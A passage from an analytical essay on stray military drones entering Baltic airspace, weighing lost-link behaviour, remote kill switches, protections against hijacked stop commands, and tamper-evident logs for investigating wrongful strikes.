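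Landing on the spot limits the danger to people below, but it may give the enemy an intact drone, with its keys and munitions. Self-destruction prevents capture but may kill people underneath. A reconnaissance drone over the sea can safely destroy itself, while an armed drone over a city should probably disarm its warhead and land somewhere empty, even if that means losing its secrets.

A drone that loses its link could instead continue its attack. Jamming encourages armies to choose this option, because an enemy could otherwise stop the drone by jamming it. But jamming would then prevent a human from intervening. A reasonable compromise would let the drone continue only against a target that a person had already selected, and only for a short time. The 2012 Pentagon directive set the limit on targets for semi-autonomous weapons.

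### Destroying a stray drone from a distance

In May 2026, after the strike on the Latvian fuel depot, Ukraine offered to send experts to the Baltic states (The Kyiv Independent, *Estonia tells Kyiv to tighten drone control after Ukraine offers experts*). Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, wanted tighter control of the drones themselves and proposed built-in "kill switches", so that if a drone left its course, it would be "possible to destroy that drone remotely and automatically" (Euromaidan Press, *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones*, 2026).

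A drone can be destroyed remotely or automatically, and interference can defeat either mechanism. Remote destruction needs a working link, which a drone several hundred kilometres inside Russia may not have. Automatic destruction needs the drone to detect that it is off course, but spoofing makes its navigation system show it on course. An automatic switch would work better if the drone compared two independent estimates of its position and treated a large disagreement as a sign of trouble. A timer is cruder but needs no outside signal. It could disarm a drone forty minutes after it should have reached its target, because by then the drone is almost certainly lost.

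It's unclear whether Ukrainian drones carry such devices. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Send Air Defense Experts to Baltic states* mentions only that the two ministers had discussed the "possibility of installing" them. The Latvian defence ministry told Army Technology that the drone over Krāslava in March had detonated itself and broken up. A safety device or a fault could have caused this, but if it was a safety device, it worked only after the drone had crossed into another country. Sytas and Golubkova reported that drones were still straying into Baltic airspace in November, six months after Pevkur's remarks.

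Destroying a drone over land is also dangerous. In March a Finnish fighter pilot identified a stray Ukrainian drone and held fire to avoid collateral damage, according to Reuters' *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine*. An official with a remote switch would have to make the same decision without the pilot's view of the ground, so it is best to destroy a stray drone before it reaches the border.

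Commentators who blame Russia have looked for solutions in the states whose airspace the drones enter. *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, recommends better detection in the Baltic states and cooperation against electronic warfare. These measures would help, but the state that launches the drone would still have its share of the work to do.

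### How an intruder could misuse a stop command

An intruder who learned to send the stop command could ground an entire fleet. A self-destruct command, which Pevkur wanted for protecting civilians, is more dangerous, because an intruder could kill civilians by sending it when the drone was over a crowded street.

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, feared that Russia might take control of Ukrainian drones and send them to places where civilians could be hurt. A stop command would help against such a hijacking only if the intruder couldn't block it. It should therefore have its own receiver and circuit, separate from the computer the intruder has seized.

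Designers can limit the damage from a stolen command by letting it do nothing except disarm the warhead and make the drone break off its attack. An intruder who steals it could then stop a strike but do nothing worse. Designers could go further and build a link that accepts no other command, so that no one could use it to steer the drone or choose a new target. An operator could still prevent a wrongful strike, and an intruder would have much less to gain. In the calculation, this would keep most of *s* while greatly reducing *h*.

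The operator would still need pictures to know when to stop an attack, so the drone would have to transmit, and an enemy might detect it. Armies would also worry about losing attacks to false stop orders, much as Strategic Air Command worried about safeguards on its missiles. Someone also has to decide who holds the key. If Ukraine gave Estonia the means to stop its drones, Estonian officers could act within seconds of seeing one on radar, but a single leak in Tallinn might let Russia stop Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports.

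### Logs that nobody can quietly change

After a wrongful strike, investigators need to know whether the operator, the software or an intruder caused it. A useful log records every command and the key that authorised it, the state of the link, the drone's estimates of its position, the software version and the picture the operator saw. The picture matters most after hidden tampering, when it may be the only evidence that clears an operator who fired on false information.

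A launching state that planned to blame a hacker would have reason to alter these records. A tamper-resistant log can reveal such changes by including in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that deleting or rewriting an entry leaves a mismatch. This works only if someone outside the unit, such as an inspector or a court, holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. Otherwise the unit can rewrite the whole log.

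Drones without a link are the hardest to investigate. Small Wars Journal pointed out that they may leave no operator logs or video, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it recorded on board. Zaporizhzhia was an exception because some of the drones failed to detonate and their computers were unencrypted. Ukrainian experts could read the stored terrain images and the code that identified the kinds of target. If Russia had encrypted the computers, the drones would have been more secure, but the evidence would probably have been lost.

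Part of this conflict between secrecy and accountability is avoidable. Before launch, the unit could deposit a sealed copy of the software, maps and target descriptions with an independent body, along with the name of the person who approved them. The drone could then stay encrypted. After a strike, investigators could compare the deposit with any wreckage to see whether somebody had changed the weapon in between. This would be especially valuable for weapons that choose their own targets, because people make their only decisions about those strikes before launch.

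Even an unaltered log can mislead investigators. It records what the sensors reported, so a spoofed position looks real unless another sensor contradicts it. If an intruder used a stolen key, the logged commands will appear to come from the authorised operator, and investigators who relied on the log alone would blame that person. They therefore also need evidence from outside the drone, such as radar tracks, ground station recordings and proof of where the operator was at the time.
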